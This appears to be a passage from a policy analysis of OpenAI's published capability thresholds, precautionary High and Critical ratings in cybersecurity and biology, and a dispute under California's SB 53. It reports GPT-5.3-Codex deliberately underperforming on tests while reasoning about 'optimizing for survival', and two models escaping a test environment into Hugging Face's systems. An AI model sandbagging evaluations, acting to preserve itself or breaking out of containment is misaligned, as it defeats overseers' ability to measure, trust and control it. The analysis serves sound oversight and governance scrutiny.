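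The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, helped fund the trial. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. Righetti, one of the two senior authors, had argued in 2024 that OpenAI lacked evidence about novices. The evidence he helped produce mostly supports the company's conclusion.

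The trial makes it harder to defend a rule that automatically rates a model High when it beats experts on written tests. It does not weaken a rule that only uses low scores to rule out a High rating. If high scores tend to overstate how much a model helps a novice, a model that scores clearly below the experts is even less likely to be dangerous. OpenAI could have published a score below which a model would not be rated High, and stated that a higher score proved nothing by itself.

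Such a rule will become less useful as models improve, because eventually all of them will beat the experts. OpenAI would then need a second step, such as treating the model as High or showing, through a trial with people, that it gives novices little help. OpenAI could also announce in advance which one it would take.

### Sensitive information and expert judgement

A company might also keep its thresholds private to avoid helping attackers. This is a good reason to withhold test questions or model answers about dangerous agents, but a much weaker reason to withhold a percentage. OpenAI does not appear to have given this reason, and it published a threshold for TroubleshootingBench in August 2025.

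Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered a similar risk when they described how they had trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. They decided the benefits of openness outweighed it because they were sharing only high-level details. A threshold gives an attacker even less, since it contains no information about how to make a model more dangerous.

Epoch AI accepted that companies have some valid reasons for secrecy but thought this was "unlikely to be the full story", because they also leave out harmless details. In one of its examples, Anthropic had published a threshold of five times the score people achieved with the internet alone, which was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. This would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range, and a threshold is of little use to readers who don't know how the scoring works.

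When a detail really is dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would then publish a statement about what it saw. OpenAI could have done this with its thresholds, since it had already given the UK institute confidential information about its safeguards.

OpenAI told METR that it rates models through a holistic process that considers more than test results. The experience with ProtocolQA partly supports this defence, because a mechanical rule could have changed o3's rating over one or two questions. A company committed to a fixed score might also have to ignore a fault it later found in the test.

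Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer judgement to fixed rules. They ask only that a company say publicly, before testing, which results would suggest a much higher risk than it expects. The company could still reach a different conclusion if it explained why. Since OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, it would mainly have to publish them.

Experts can also state their expectations when they have no human scores to use as a threshold. Wallace and colleagues had none for OpenAI's simulated networks, but wrote that they expected a cybersecurity professional to complete every scenario. They added that success would not guarantee a High rating, but poor results would strongly indicate that a model lacked skills needed to carry out attacks by itself.

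## The precautionary rating in cybersecurity, 2026

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind, in which poor results count for more than good ones, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. As with ChatGPT agent in biology, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" without mentioning this doubt, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

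### Three tests without published pass marks

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It chose a test for each one:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find and exploit advanced flaws.
- Cyber Range, an expanded set of simulated networks, tests whether it can carry out a whole attack. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.
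- CVE-Bench tests whether it can exploit real flaws in web applications consistently. OpenAI used 34 challenges and ran each three times.

Each test has a "canary threshold", a score that serves as an early warning. OpenAI wrote that "excelling on all three evaluations is necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High, so missing any one threshold rules out that rating. This is a clearer criterion for ruling out High than OpenAI had given for o3. A model that passes all three tests might be High, and OpenAI treats it as if it were. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High.

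But OpenAI did not state the three thresholds in the text of the card, and readers cannot work them out from the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) repeats the rule for a general-purpose model and adds results for a smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range scenarios passed | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 8 of 15 | Below High |
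| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 11 of 15 | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | Not given | Below High |

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the "operational consistency" required for High, a skill it measures with CVE-Bench. If the model's 87% on CVE-Bench missed the threshold, GPT-5.4 Thinking's 86% should have missed it too, yet OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking met all three thresholds. Perhaps GPT-5.2-Codex failed on Cyber Range instead, or OpenAI judged consistency in some other way. On CVE-Bench, the difference between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102.

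OpenAI gave no reason for rating GPT-5.4 mini below High in cybersecurity. It reported only two scores, 83% on CVE-Bench and 81% on the capture-the-flag challenges, where GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 88%. If OpenAI followed its own rule, at least one of the mini's results must have been below a threshold, but readers cannot tell which.

A model that passes these tests may also still be far from dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked defenders who might interrupt an attack. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a separate set of long attack scenarios, and the model solved none. GPT-5.4 Thinking later solved five of 11, though its average success rate was 11%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* described a High rating as "a conservative deployment posture" that the canary thresholds may trigger. That description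 is fair, because the rule is designed to catch models that might be High, including some that are not.

Clearing a model because it fails a test also assumes that it tried to pass. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. The underperformance could not have kept the model's biology rating down, since OpenAI already treated it as High. Such behavior matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI used low scores to rule out a High rating.

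### An undefined condition and California's SB 53

The February rating led to a legal dispute within days. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework must explain how a company will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Large developers must describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but the law does not set those thresholds or require companies to publish test scores.

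The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) when OpenAI uses a model rated High widely inside the company. Without them, a model that can hack might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before the release.

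OpenAI replied that it had complied. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model but reviewed the activity afterwards, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks.

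Whether OpenAI needed the safeguards therefore depended on long-range autonomy, for which it had no threshold. The company wrote that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Before SB 53, this would have been another complaint about a vague rating, but the law was now in force and the vagueness made it hard to tell whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

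OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that quickly loses track of its goal is less likely to escape or carry out long-term sabotage. But OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model is mixed. In the same card, it wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre also saw the model keep making new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

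Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. This seems to be the strongest part of the complaint, because SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, summarised the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, but the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

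### GPT-5.6 and the line below Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three High in cybersecurity. The dispute was now over the line between High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

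OpenAI said Sol was below Critical because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it had found flaws and built parts of an attack but had not produced a complete one by itself. This specific reason suggests that doing so would have counted against a rating below Critical. OpenAI added that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol, tested without its cyber safeguards, had found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in "multiple real systems". That resembles the first route to a Critical rating, but OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be.

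Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Several safety experts said the incident appeared to meet the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

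Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts but saw room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws covered "all severity levels". Dividing the credit between two models, one of which was stronger than Sol, is also a problem. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report after a review. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works".

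The incident also weakened OpenAI's February defence. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said would require the extra safeguards. Johnston asked where those safeguards were.

On 6 August OpenAI updated two of the models. In the new system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), it listed which cyber tests it used for which level:

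| Purpose | Tests |
|---|---|
| High threshold | Capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench |
| Critical threshold | VulnLMP, which tests whether a model can find flaws in widely used software and build working attacks |
| Information only | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro |

This is an improvement on the o1 card, which left readers to guess which tests mattered. But OpenAI still did not state the thresholds for the two High tests in the text. It gave Sol's score of 97% on the capture-the-flag challenges but described the other results only as above or below the threshold. It rated both updated models below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions.

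OpenAI also departed from its February rule. The updated Luna scored below the CVE-Bench threshold and passed eight of 13 Cyber Range scenarios, fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex passed on the same set. If passing every test is necessary for a High rating, Luna should have been rated below High, but OpenAI cautiously treated it as High. The company may have changed the rule, since Cyber Range was no longer on its list of tests for the High threshold, but it did not explain the change.

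### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August OpenAI said early results for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI had used the same precautionary reasoning for the High level, one below Critical. OpenAI also said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had reached a firmer conclusion, stating in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". According to OpenAI, a suitably equipped Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out new attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had rated earlier models High because it could not rule that level out, but it now claimed that Astra had the dangerous ability.

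The best-known scores do not explain that conclusion. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, but OpenAI had classed both tests as informational a month earlier. OpenAI had linked a different test, VulnLMP, to Critical.

A Critical rating did not prevent Astra's release. The framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections. It initially blocked uses such as creating exploits and reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers. The case for releasing Astra depends on these safeguards, just as the case for releasing GPT-5 depended on its biology safeguards.

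### In biology, a reversal and published thresholds

OpenAI moved further towards its critics' position in biology, where it reconsidered its precautionary rating of GPT-5 in March 2026. In the GPT-5.4 card's section on GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI cited the large trial of novices by Hong and colleagues as "compelling evidence that GPT-5 in fact did not reach High capability in biology". It also rated GPT-5.4 mini below High, but continued to treat its stronger models as High.

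This showed what would persuade OpenAI to lower a rating, which it had left open in 2025. OpenAI gave more weight to a trial with people than to test scores that pointed slightly the other way. The mini model beat GPT-5 on three of four biology tests if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers.

"Compelling" is too strong, though, since the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. OpenAI acknowledged that a model might help more under better conditions but said this was "not the relevant standard". The trial made the lower rating more plausible, but OpenAI had also changed how it treated the remaining doubt. In August 2025 it had rated GPT-5 High without proof that the model was dangerous, but now it lowered the rating while safety was still unproven.

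Then, in the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a numerical threshold for each of its four tests for a High rating in biology.

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score in July |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge, counting refusals as correct | 80% | 84.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% |

OpenAI wrote that the models had passed three of the four and "should thus be precautionarily treated as High". It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It also gave thresholds for three tests of the Critical level, and the models reached none of them.

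The August update was a fairer test of the method because OpenAI had published the thresholds a month before. Both updated models again passed three of the four tests for High. For Critical, OpenAI skipped one of the three tests because the models had already fallen short on the other two. Under its "currently applicable majority rule", the third result could not have changed the rating. Readers could therefore work out which results would have led to a different rating, something critics had been asking for since 2024.

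The thresholds also fit OpenAI's reversal on GPT-5. By the scores OpenAI reported in March, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini each pass only one of the four tests, while GPT-5.4 Thinking passes three if refusals count as correct. If a model were rated High for passing most of the tests, only GPT-5.4 Thinking of these three would be High, which matches OpenAI's ratings.

The result still depends on the choice of human baseline. For the tacit knowledge questions, OpenAI used the experts' consensus score of 80%, which is higher than GPT-5's 74%. In 2025 it had also reported the experts' 80th percentile, which was 63%. With that baseline, GPT-5 would pass two of the four tests, and a majority rule would not settle its rating. OpenAI also described the 54% threshold for ProtocolQA as the experts' 80th percentile, although in March it had called the same number their consensus score.
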